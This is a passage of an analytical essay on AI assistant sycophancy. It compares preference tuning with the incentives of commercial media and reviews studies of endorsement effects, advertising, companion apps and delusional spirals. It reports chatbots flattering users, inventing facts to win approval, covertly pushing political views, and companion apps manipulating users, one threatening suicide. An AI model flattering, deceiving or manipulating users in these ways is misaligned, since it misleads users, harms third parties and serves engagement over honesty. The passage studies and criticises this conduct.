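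| Did neither | 68% | 72% |

Most replies, whether from humans or models, took no explicit side. The models endorsed users about twice as often as humans did and objected only about one-sixth as often. "Reluctant to criticise" therefore describes these assistants more accurately than "constantly approving".

The forum-post comparison is harsher on the models than it looks, because the researchers selected posts that the forum had condemned, which fixed the human score at zero. When participants in Isley's experiment judged similar posts, they blamed the poster only 62% of the time. Some of the models' leniency may therefore be reasonable disagreement with Reddit, although Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead.

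They ran these tests between March and August 2025. Isley and colleagues measured newer models, but in a different way. They presented each forum dispute twice, once as the poster had told it and once as a neutral account in the third person, and compared how much blame the model assigned to the poster. Their score works out as

score = ½ + ½ × (share of cases where the poster's telling reduced the blame − share where it increased the blame).

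A score of 0.5 means no overall tilt. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so telling the story from the poster's side did not make them more lenient on balance. Llama 4 Scout, an older model that anyone can download, scored 0.56, which means verdicts that moved in the poster's favour outnumbered those that moved against the poster by 12 percentage points.

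This is good news about one kind of sycophancy, and it doesn't contradict the earlier results. A model would also score 0.5 if it excused everybody, whoever told the story, or if its verdicts shifted often but equally in both directions. Isley and colleagues tested only the effect of the poster's perspective in moral disputes, so they warn against concluding that the newer models are independent in general.

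They also found that kindness and deference can be separated but tend to occur together. Instructions to be more receptive raised Claude's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When each model instead wrote its reply first and then reworded it to be receptive while keeping its original judgement, Claude scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50.

### What the assistant alters

Film studios and broadcasters take their material from the wider culture, such as novels or the daily work of the police. When someone asks an assistant for advice, much of the material is the user's own account. The first two consequences Baran and Davis list, selecting narrowly from everyday life and dramatising it, have fairly close equivalents in this advice.

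Sycophantic replies select by leaving out objections, much as a police drama leaves out the paperwork. When a user has quarrelled with a sister, for example, the reply omits the sister's reasons. The 3% rate of explicit criticism suggests that such omissions are common, though a reply can raise the other side's reasons without criticising anyone. In Cheng's live chats, the flattering version of the assistant brought up the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical version did. The researchers had instructed it to side with the user, so this result illustrates what flattery leaves out but doesn't show how often commercial assistants do the same.

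Sycophancy's equivalent of dramatisation is exaggerating the merits of what remains. In one of the forum posts, visitors to a park with no bins left their rubbish bags hanging from a tree branch. The top comment explained that parks without bins expect people to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the visitors' intention to clean up after themselves "commendable". Its reply kept the basic facts but presented the visitors as considerate people let down by the park's management.

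The alteration is easier to notice than it is in television, because the user wrote the original account and can scroll up to it, whereas a viewer of a detective series has seldom read the police records. This probably offers little protection. If the user never mentioned the sister's reasons, they are missing from both the account and the reply, and the user won't notice the omission by comparing the two.

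Arendt's test, which compares a work with its rewritten version, can therefore reveal the exaggeration but miss the omission. Finding the omission requires comparing the reply with what an assistant that was not trying to please the user would have advised. The two tellings in Isley's study are a rough attempt at this comparison, and the three newer models reached much the same verdicts in both. If this result holds more widely, the alteration premise may be true of how these models present their advice but not of their conclusions.

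Omitting objections isn't always a distortion either. It is one when the user wants a judgement, but a student preparing for a debate who asks for the best case for lowering the voting age wants one side and knows that another exists.

### What endorsement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, on a total of 2,405 American participants, to test how taking a user's side affects that user. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole and read a single reply. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy during a family Christmas at his brother's home, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Some participants read a reply saying he was not in the wrong, and others read one criticising his timing. In the third experiment, participants discussed their own conflicts in the live chat.

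The table compares people who received an endorsement with people who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with friendly or machine-like replies | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

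Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. The messages add to the ratings by showing what people chose to write when nobody had asked them directly about an apology.

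Neither a friendly, informal style nor a label saying whether an AI or a human wrote the reply made a significant difference to these effects, although people who believed an AI had written it trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality. The effects also held across differences in age, personality and familiarity with AI, which is evidence against the idea that flattery affects only the gullible.

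The main problem is that the live-chat experiment compared flattery with criticism, so it can't show how much of the difference arose because flattery made people surer of themselves and how much because criticism made them less sure. The researchers told one version of the assistant to treat the user's conduct as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as the opposite, so neither version weighed the case. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

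The three experiments also have opposite strengths. Participants had nothing at stake in the imagined disputes, but the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, which gave some basis for calling the endorsement unwarranted. In the live chats, participants cared about the outcome, but the conflicts were too ambiguous to provide that basis. The effects were in the same direction in both settings, so an assistant's verdict likely does influence how people see their own conduct. How much harm commercial assistants do in this way depends on how often their endorsements are mistaken, which no experiment has measured for the conflicts people bring to them.

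### Why people prefer it and whether they notice

The fourth premise is that recipients either prefer the altered version or cannot see the change. In all three experiments, people preferred endorsing replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones. In the experiment with friendly and machine-like replies and in the live chats, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the endorsing assistant. They rated that assistant 6–9% higher for integrity, although it had done nothing to demonstrate it.

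In Cheng's live chats, endorsing users instead of criticising them raised quality ratings by 0.46 points. Politeness can't explain the preference, since the instructions for both versions asked for a polite, respectful and empathic tone. In Isley's experiment, making harsh Reddit comments more receptive raised their ratings by 1.5 points out of seven, but doing the same to AI replies, which were already fairly receptive, raised them by only 0.13. The two studies used different procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a developer training an assistant on user approval can gain at first from tact, and that once the assistant is tactful, siding with the user wins more approval than extra tact.

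People's behaviour outside experiments is harder to interpret. Eisikovits and Turner report in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* that complaints about GPT-5 led OpenAI to restore subscribers' access to the warmer, more agreeable model it had replaced. Complaining to keep the old model is stronger evidence of preference than a rating, but those subscribers may have valued its warmth and merely put up with its tendency to agree.

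The evidence that people fail to notice flattery is more mixed. Schneier's remark that participants found sycophantic and objective replies equally neutral appears to rest on what they wrote after the live chats. Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of those who talked to the flattering version and 8% of those who talked to the critical version described it as objective or unbiased, a difference that is not significant. But more than 90% of participants did not mention objectivity at all, so the result is weak evidence of what most of them noticed.

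Three other experiments address the question more directly. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots also raised participants' opinions of themselves on a number of desirable traits. People may therefore notice an assistant's agreement and take it as a sign of fairness. If so, the two halves of the fourth premise reinforce each other, because a person has no reason to correct an adviser who seems both pleasant and impartial.

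Batzner and colleagues argue that flattery is something people perceive, but none of the sycophancy studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived it. They suggest that researchers who don't ask people whether they feel flattered should use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

Later experiments have partly addressed the objection by asking participants about trust, quality and bias. The objection also raises an important point about what counts as evidence. A model that abandons a correct answer when someone asks "Are you sure?" may be unreliable rather than sycophantic, and might switch just as often in response to meaningless prompts. But people's perceptions can't define sycophancy, because that would exclude the most successful flattery, which its recipient doesn't recognise.

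### When flattery does harm

The MIT researchers LaMontagne describes doubt that sycophancy is always harmful. One of them, Raphaël Raux, compares an assistant to a friend whose advice is easier to accept when it comes with some kindness. The researchers suggest that an unconfident new employee might benefit from more encouragement and an experienced manager from less. They are running an experiment that varies the answer and the tone separately and measures how good people's decisions are, but they haven't yet reported results.

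Much of what they defend is tact, which isn't sycophancy by the definition above. But false praise may sometimes help too. A new employee who hears that a mediocre first report is good may stay in the job and learn to write better ones, whereas an accurate assessment might have made them give up. The praise would still be sycophantic, because the definition requires only that it exceed what the report deserves, not that the employee be worse off. The gap premise therefore needs its own evidence, even for plainly sycophantic replies.

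There are costs, however, that don't depend on how things turn out for the individual. One is epistemic, which means that it concerns what people are able to know. An endorsement is informative only if the adviser sometimes withholds it. By the ordinary rules of probability,

chance that an endorsed plan is sound ≤ share of plans that are sound ÷ share of plans endorsed.

Suppose that half of all plans are sound, and that an assistant endorses 87% of those on which it gives a clear verdict, as the models did with users' actions in Cheng's tests. Even if it never rejects a sound plan, its endorsement raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50% to only about 57% (0.50 ÷ 0.87). An adviser who endorses 39% of plans could in principle endorse only sound ones. A user who mistakes the assistant for such an adviser will become much more confident than the endorsement justifies. Something like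 this may have happened in Cheng's experiment with labelled replies, where an endorsement had a larger effect on people who thought its source was objective.

An assistant's sycophancy towards others also harms people whose work is good. If it praises nearly every poem, a talented poet learns almost nothing from its praise, even though that praise is deserved.

Some of the moral harm falls on people outside the conversation. The woman who had the miscarriage never saw the reply assuring her brother-in-law that he had done nothing wrong, so she couldn't answer it. If that reassurance makes him less likely to apologise, it harms her. The happy ending of a television film rarely harms anyone in this way, because viewers don't usually ask a film to settle a quarrel with a relative.

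Flattery can also wrong the user, even when it is pleasant and the decision turns out well. Someone who asks for an honest opinion has chosen to hear any bad news, and flattery overrides that choice without their knowledge. Someone who knowingly asks for a pep talk is not wronged in this way, but they can't consent on behalf of others, such as a relative who is owed an apology.

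## Who pays and what is sold

The likeness premise is that an assistant tuned on approval is the same kind of producer as a broadcaster that depends on ratings. Both select for a measured response, but their costs differ greatly. A television channel spends nothing extra when a viewer leaves the set on all evening, whereas an AI company pays for computing power on every reply, so it loses money on someone who chats all evening on a free account.

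Smythe thought that advertiser-funded media sell their audience. Applying his idea to assistants means asking who the customer is and what that customer buys, and the answer varies even within ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, business products, usage-based fees from software developers, and advertising. Companion apps, which offer simulated friends and partners, are a different business.

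| Source of income | Customer | What the customer buys | What the company gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The user | Access to the assistant | Renewals |
| Business use | An employer or developer | Access, often priced by use | Results the client can check, and volume |
| Advertising | The advertiser | A place beside a relevant conversation | Return visits and talk about purchases |
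| Companion app | Mostly the user | A simulated relationship | Attachment, return visits and extra purchases |

### Subscriptions and heavy users

A subscriber with a 10% chance of cancelling each month stays for ten months on average. If use and the chance of cancelling stay constant,

expected profit from a subscriber = (monthly price − cost per message × messages per month) ÷ monthly chance of cancelling.

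Suppose a plan costs $20 a month, each message costs the company one cent, and a typical subscriber sends 400 messages a month and has a 10% chance of cancelling each month. The expected profit over the whole subscription is ($20 − $4) ÷ 0.10 = $160. If the assistant becomes more flattering and the subscriber sends 600 messages a month, the profit falls to $140. But if the flattery also cuts the chance of cancelling to 8%, the profit rises to $175. A subscriber who sends 2,500 messages a month loses the company $5 a month.

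The prices are invented, but the same incentives apply to flat subscriptions generally. The company has a strong reason to keep subscribers, but no reason to want long conversations. Flattery is profitable if it keeps people subscribed, and Cheng's participants said they were more likely to return to the assistant that endorsed them. Good results also keep subscribers, but only if people can recognise those results before the next renewal.

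Anthropic depends on subscriptions and business contracts. Its *Claude is a space to think* promises that Claude will stay free of advertising and argues that the most useful conversation might be a short one. The company allows that it may have to revisit the decision, and says it would explain its reasons if it did. It also uses the promise to market Claude. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign, whose theme was that ads were coming to AI but not to Claude. Without advertisers, Anthropic has one less incentive to hold people's attention, but it still has an incentive to win renewals.

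### When an employer pays

When developers pay by use, each extra message brings the provider more money, unlike under a flat subscription. But these clients have to justify the expense. A software company whose assistant approves faulty code will find out when the code fails, and it can switch to another provider. The incentive for sycophancy is therefore probably weakest with these clients.

The precedent is stronger where a business can't easily check the assistant's work. An executive who asks an assistant to assess a merger plan would enjoy flattery and may also decide whether the company renews the contract. If the plan is bad, the merger may still take years to fail.

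### Advertising in the chat window

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements for American adults using ChatGPT's free version or its cheapest subscription, Go, which costs $8 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay (Tom's Guide, *People want to use a lot of AI*). By the end of August, advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The rate rose from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. Even the holiday rate would be only about 9% of that, so OpenAI still earns most of its money from people and businesses that pay for the product.

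Google, too, already sells advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October it extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google DeepMind was also recruiting an engineering director to bring advertising to the Gemini app (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). Microsoft's Copilot carried advertisements before ChatGPT did.

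Advertising can turn a free user's messages from a cost into a source of income. If a message costs one cent to answer and earns an average of one and a half cents from advertisers, the company gains half a cent each time the user writes. OpenAI's terms reflect this trade by letting free users refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

Chat assistants can sell advertisers access to users based on what they are discussing, whereas advertisers bought Smythe's audience by age, sex and income. OpenAI planned to place an advertisement below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. Google's job listing describes using several messages in a chat to match a user with advertisements. OpenAI's pitch to advertisers calls ChatGPT the place "where decisions take shape". A hotel can use ChatGPT to advertise to someone who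 is choosing where to stay, not just to television viewers who might want a hotel one day.

OpenAI said it would keep advertisements away from health, mental health and politics, which weakens the link between advertising and the most worrying kinds of flattery. A three-hour conversation about grief should earn it no advertising revenue and cost a good deal to run. OpenAI could still gain indirectly, because a person who found the assistant comforting may return later to ask about hotels. Advertising creates a more direct incentive to steer people towards buying things. Anthropic gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without advertisers would consider stress, habits and the bedroom, but advertising would add an incentive to look for something to sell.

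OpenAI has promised that advertisements won't influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That promise doesn't cover return visits, so OpenAI could keep it while pursuing a goal like its 2025 target of 5% more daily users. Anthropic argues that even clearly separate advertisements would reward a company for increasing both time spent and return visits.

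Altman himself had pointed out a related problem in November 2025, when he said that advertisements on a Google search "are dependent on Google doing badly" (quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*). Presumably he meant that nobody needs to click on an advertisement below a perfect answer, which would also be true of ChatGPT.

These are statements of intent, and outsiders can only partly test them. A researcher could send the same questions to the free and paid versions and compare the recommendations. A difference would be strong evidence that advertising had affected the answers. Finding none would prove less, because if both versions use the same model, training that favoured advertisers would change paying subscribers' answers too. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions OpenAI's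 assurances because Facebook kept running fraudulent and harmful advertisements after it knew about the damage. Facebook's record is a good reason to want checks, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI has done.

### Companion apps

A companion app sells attachment. If a lonely user makes friends and stops needing the app, the company loses a customer even though the user is better off. This conflict between the company's income and the user's interests is more direct than with any other kind of assistant.

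*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines five of the most popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription on each app, and others annotated the recordings. The team counted 87 places where an app misled users or hid or delayed information they needed. Linky offers daily tasks and slot-machine games. HiWaifu suggests similar characters whenever the user closes a chat and plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opens one, which makes its business quite close to commercial television.

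The chatbots' own messages can be more troubling than the menus around them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. Some begged for love, started arguments or made unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

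Hardly any of that is flattery. A user who keeps chatting because a companion threatens suicide raises engagement without approving of the threat. Training on approval might discourage such messages, since users would presumably rate them badly. The comparison with ratings is therefore strong for companion apps, but it predicts other behavior besides sycophancy.

The study is limited evidence about incentives. Its participants came from online forums, and some had already posted about their relationships, so it can't show how common these messages are. Chat logs also can't show whether a company trained its companion to cling to users. A model trained on many romantic dramas might produce a jealous lover without anyone intending it. Rauh and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a manipulative interface by its effect on the user's welfare, regardless of the designer's intent.

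General assistants can drift into the same role. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used assistants such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved to personal ones, often because therapy was too expensive or hard to find. They valued the help and worried about depending on it, but mostly kept using the assistants. The paper attributes this partly to companies optimising their systems for engagement. The interviews are good evidence of how people come to rely on an assistant, but they can't show what a company trains for, because users can't see that. Long nightly conversations on a $20 subscription cost the company money, but it benefits financially when reliance makes the user reluctant to cancel.

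### Training models to win an audience

Outsiders rarely see how commercial pressure affects a model, so El and Zou (2025) created that pressure themselves in *Moloch's Bargain*. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

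For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, given short biographies, simulated an audience of twenty people, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models head-to-head against the originals on 1,024 new items per job, and had GPT-4o check the messages for falsehoods and other harmful content.

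The table gives results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means that the trained model won 55.9% of its contests.

| Job and problem | Model | Gain over 50% | Problem before training | Problem after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresents the product | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
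| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not include the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The models did all this despite instructions to stay truthful.

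The paper's abstract gives more dramatic figures: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The increases in harmful content are relative, so the 188.6% is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. The sales and election figures each combine different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales misrepresented products only 5.7% more often, and the 14.0% comes from the version trained with text feedback. The election gain comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points in votes in that run.

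Llama's social media posts, by contrast, won more often while containing less disinformation. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by averages of 18% and 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Selecting for approval can therefore make a model less truthful, depending on the model and the audience.

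A simulated audience lets researchers compare the same model before and after training, which is the right way to test whether training changed it. Its preferences can also resemble people's. In a check limited to one model and one task, human participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation predicted.

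The simulated shopper, however, never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the case isn't silicone. Real customers return goods, leave bad reviews and look up facts, and El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people might reduce the dishonesty for that reason. The simulation leaves out most of what could make the "no correction" premise false. It may also reward a style that one language model rates highly in another's output. Every message also went to twenty people at once, so the experiment models advertising more closely than private conversation.

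### Do the producers know?

Baran and Davis charge that the people who run the culture industry do not know their effects or deny them. The charge of denial does not fit the main AI laboratories well. Anthropic has written that it wants to avoid AI systems exploiting users' emotions for engagement or revenue, whether because of their training or because of "the business incentives of their creators". Meta's researchers published their finding that helpfulness fell when they trained a model on users' heart reactions. Some of this knowledge has also affected practice. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to tune a model on election content, although they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

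It is fairer to accuse the companies of ignorance, which they partly admit. Nobody at Meta set out to build a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. When Anthropic explained its decision against advertising, it said that it was still learning how models turn training goals into behaviour, so an advertising business could have unpredictable results.

But a company can also know what it is doing and carry on, which Baran and Davis leave out of their charge. As Vecchione and colleagues point out, OpenAI acknowledged after April 2025 that it had not treated excessive validation as a reason to block a launch. It then kept a version it knew to be somewhat sycophantic in service for months. We can't tell from published admissions how often this happens, since companies choose what to publish. The makers of companion apps have a much weaker claim to candour. Replika's maker, for example, markets it as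 improving mental well-being, while Rauh and colleagues found manipulative design in all five apps they examined.

### Whether the comparison needs an advertiser

Advertising is neither necessary nor sufficient for the damage that critics of mass media described. Adorno and Horkheimer's main examples included films, which cinemas sold to their viewers, and American newspapers became more informative while advertising helped to pay for them. The critics' complaint could therefore apply to an assistant without advertisements, although on Smythe's theory such an assistant is not like television, because nobody is buying its audience.

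OpenAI released the flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, nine months before announcing that it would carry advertisements. The company already had reasons to want more users, even though it was not selling their attention to anyone.

Money may not be necessary either. El and Zou's models earned no money from their simulated customers, yet some of the models learned to invent facts. A charity that gave away an assistant and tuned it on thumbs-up clicks could also end up with an assistant that flatters its users. Calling that commodification would be odd, because nothing would be for sale. The likeness premise requires only a producer whose product changes according to the approval it wins.

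Income from returning users better explains why flattery persists than how it starts. After someone notices the problem, a charity could give user approval less weight and lose only some popularity. A company that did the same might lose renewals or advertising income, and its competitors might not follow.

Payment for return visits doesn't always corrupt advice. One of Vecchione's participants turned to an assistant because they could not afford $200 for therapy. A therapist who charges by the session also earns more when clients keep coming back, and could keep them by agreeing with everything they say. But therapists have professional duties that forbid this, and can lose their licence if they breach them.

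## How a conversation differs from a broadcast

An assistant talks to one person at a time, as a therapist does, while a broadcaster sends the same programme to everyone. Critics of mass media based their argument on studies of crowds, so their argument may not apply to private conversations. It may also understate the danger, because a crowd has some protections that a person talking alone to an assistant lacks.

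### The orator and the flatterer

In the *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3*, 1925), Plato's Socrates defines flattery as serving someone's pleasure "without regard for the better and the worse". His standard example is cookery. A doctor studies the patient and can explain the treatment, but a cook relies on memory of what people usually enjoy. Socrates says that if the two competed before a jury of children, the doctor would starve. Preference tuning resembles the cook's method because it works from a record of what people liked and doesn't require an explanation of why they liked it.

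Socrates then asks whether flattery works only on one soul or also on many at once, and his opponent Callicles agrees that it works on both. Socrates extends the charge to choral poets and tragedians, who aim to gratify their spectators, and asks whether politicians treat the Athenian assembly like children in the same way. On this account, flattery is the same fault whether the audience is a friend or a crowd.

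About five centuries later, Plutarch wrote an essay on private flattery, *How to know a flatterer from a friend* (*Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*). His flatterer hunts with the hunter, reads with the scholar and drinks with the drinker. An orator must give everyone the same speech, but the flatterer has no fixed opinions that anyone could catch him contradicting. Self-love also helps him by making his victims poor judges of themselves. Plutarch therefore gives a reason to expect private flattery to be harder to detect, even if ratings and user approval should be treated alike for the reason Plato gives.

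### Fitting one person

In Steiner's model, rival channels duplicate light entertainment because each programme has to attract many viewers at once. An assistant doesn't, so it can explain valve radios to one person and medieval tax law to the next, although neither subject would draw a large television audience. The selection premise still applies, but it no longer implies that everyone gets much the same thing. People with unusual interests benefit greatly from this, and the critics of mass culture had no comparable benefit to weigh against their complaints.

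Users can still approve of a tailored answer that doesn't benefit them, and tailoring makes flattery more precise. An assistant can praise the third line of a user's poem, while an orator needs a compliment that suits the whole crowd.

How closely an assistant is tailored to each user depends on whose approval the developer tunes it on. A model tuned on everyone's pooled approval can learn a general habit, such as agreeing with whoever is asking. It will then give opposite opinions to users who disagree with each other. This is pseudo-individualisation, because the habit is standard and only the details vary. A developer could instead tune a separate assistant on each user's approval.

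Suppose that two-thirds of users prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one by 65 to 35, and the other third prefer the correction by the same margin. Pooled together, they prefer agreement by 55 to 45. With the tuning formula given earlier, β = 0.1 and a model that starts at even odds, the assistants would agree this often:

| Whose approval trains the assistant | With users who prefer agreement | With users who prefer correction | Average |
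|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, pooled | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Each user's own | 99.8% | 0.2% | 67% |

In this example, personal tuning reduces the total amount of agreement and gives a third of users the critical assistant they wanted. The other two-thirds fare worse, and they may well be the people who most need correction. When ratings were pooled, they heard a correction about one time in eight, because the pool included people who like being corrected. With their own assistants, they hear one about once in 500 replies.

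Pooling also makes the problem easier to correct. Testers who find that a shared model flatters have found a fault that affects all its users. With a million personal assistants, they would have to know which ones to test.

### Who chooses the subject

A broadcaster decides what its programmes are about, but in a conversation the user usually decides. This limits how far a company can push its own agenda, as a recent experiment on political persuasion showed.

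For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This continued for eight weeks, while another group used an unmodified chatbot. The second group then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

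The researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote. The eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, though the data are consistent with anything from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it touches on jobs and money, and after the first five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities were no more persuaded than the rest.

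Timing explains part of the contrast, because people answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among those who had given the chatbot a chance to argue covertly in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

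The result is reassuring about advertisers or politicians who might want to steer users through an assistant. It is less reassuring about flattery, because almost any message that contains an opinion or a plan gives an assistant something to endorse. Users' self-love may also be strongest on the topics they bring up most often, such as their work and their quarrels.

Training on approval may even favour flattery over propaganda. Velez and colleagues took opening messages from the covert group and generated a second reply to each, with instructions to persuade openly. A reward model standing in for users' preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on approval would therefore probably discourage an assistant from lecturing people but give it no reason to stop agreeing with them.

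### When each reply shapes the next message

The happy ending of the 1998 TV film *Brave New World* stayed the same however its viewers reacted. In a conversation, each reply depends on the user's last message, which depends on the assistant's previous reply, so a small error can grow.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of this loop. They wanted to explain "delusional spirals", in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs during long exchanges with a chatbot. Their simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, starts with 50% confidence either way, and reasons perfectly from what she hears. In the model vaccines are in fact safe. Each round has four steps:

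1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of news. Each has a 60% chance of suggesting safety and a 40% chance of suggesting danger.
3. An impartial reply passes on one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
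4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Since 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, each report that suggests danger multiplies the odds she gives to danger by 1.5, and each report that suggests safety divides them by 1.5. One alarming report takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. When alarming reports outnumber reassuring ones by twelve, she is over 99% confident of something false, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

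An impartial chatbot usually prevents this, because 60% of its reports suggest safety whatever the user says. When a chatbot always flatters, its reports follow the user's opinions, so a few early doubts can determine the outcome. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with the impartial chatbot but occurred in half of the conversations with the one that always flattered. Their rate was significantly above the baseline even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

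The spiral is not inevitable, though. Half of the users who talked to the worst chatbot ended up confident of the truth, because that was the opinion it happened to reinforce, and users who started out more confident of the truth spiralled less often. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* therefore overstates the risk when it describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism.

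Restricting the chatbot to true statements led to fewer spirals but did not eliminate them. Only 40% of the news in the model is alarming, but a chatbot that can choose between two items has at least one alarming item in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). A user who keeps voicing fears can therefore hear mostly alarming news even though every item is true.

Warning the user also helped. A warned user judges from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot is and discounts its claims accordingly. Spirals became much rarer, but they remained more common than the baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Heavier flattery was easier to spot. Warned users did worse with a chatbot that flattered them using only true statements than with one that invented evidence, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias.

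The model's main weakness is that its user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. She has no doctor or friends to consult, and she never asks for the evidence on the other side. Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a spiral, but that limit holds only for people who rely on the chatbot alone. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or mental illness, but it can't show how common spirals are.

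*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them found through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot's model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They used a language model to label each message for 28 features, and in a check, its labels matched those of the majority of human labellers 78% of the time.

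More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some sign of sycophancy. That figure is hard to interpret because the team counted as sycophantic any reply that summarised the user's words to show understanding, which a good listener might also do. It is more telling that 37.5% of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In one, the chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions of dollars.

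The researchers also tested which messages predicted a longer conversation, allowing for how far it had already progressed. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, overstated its abilities or told the user that something had grand significance.

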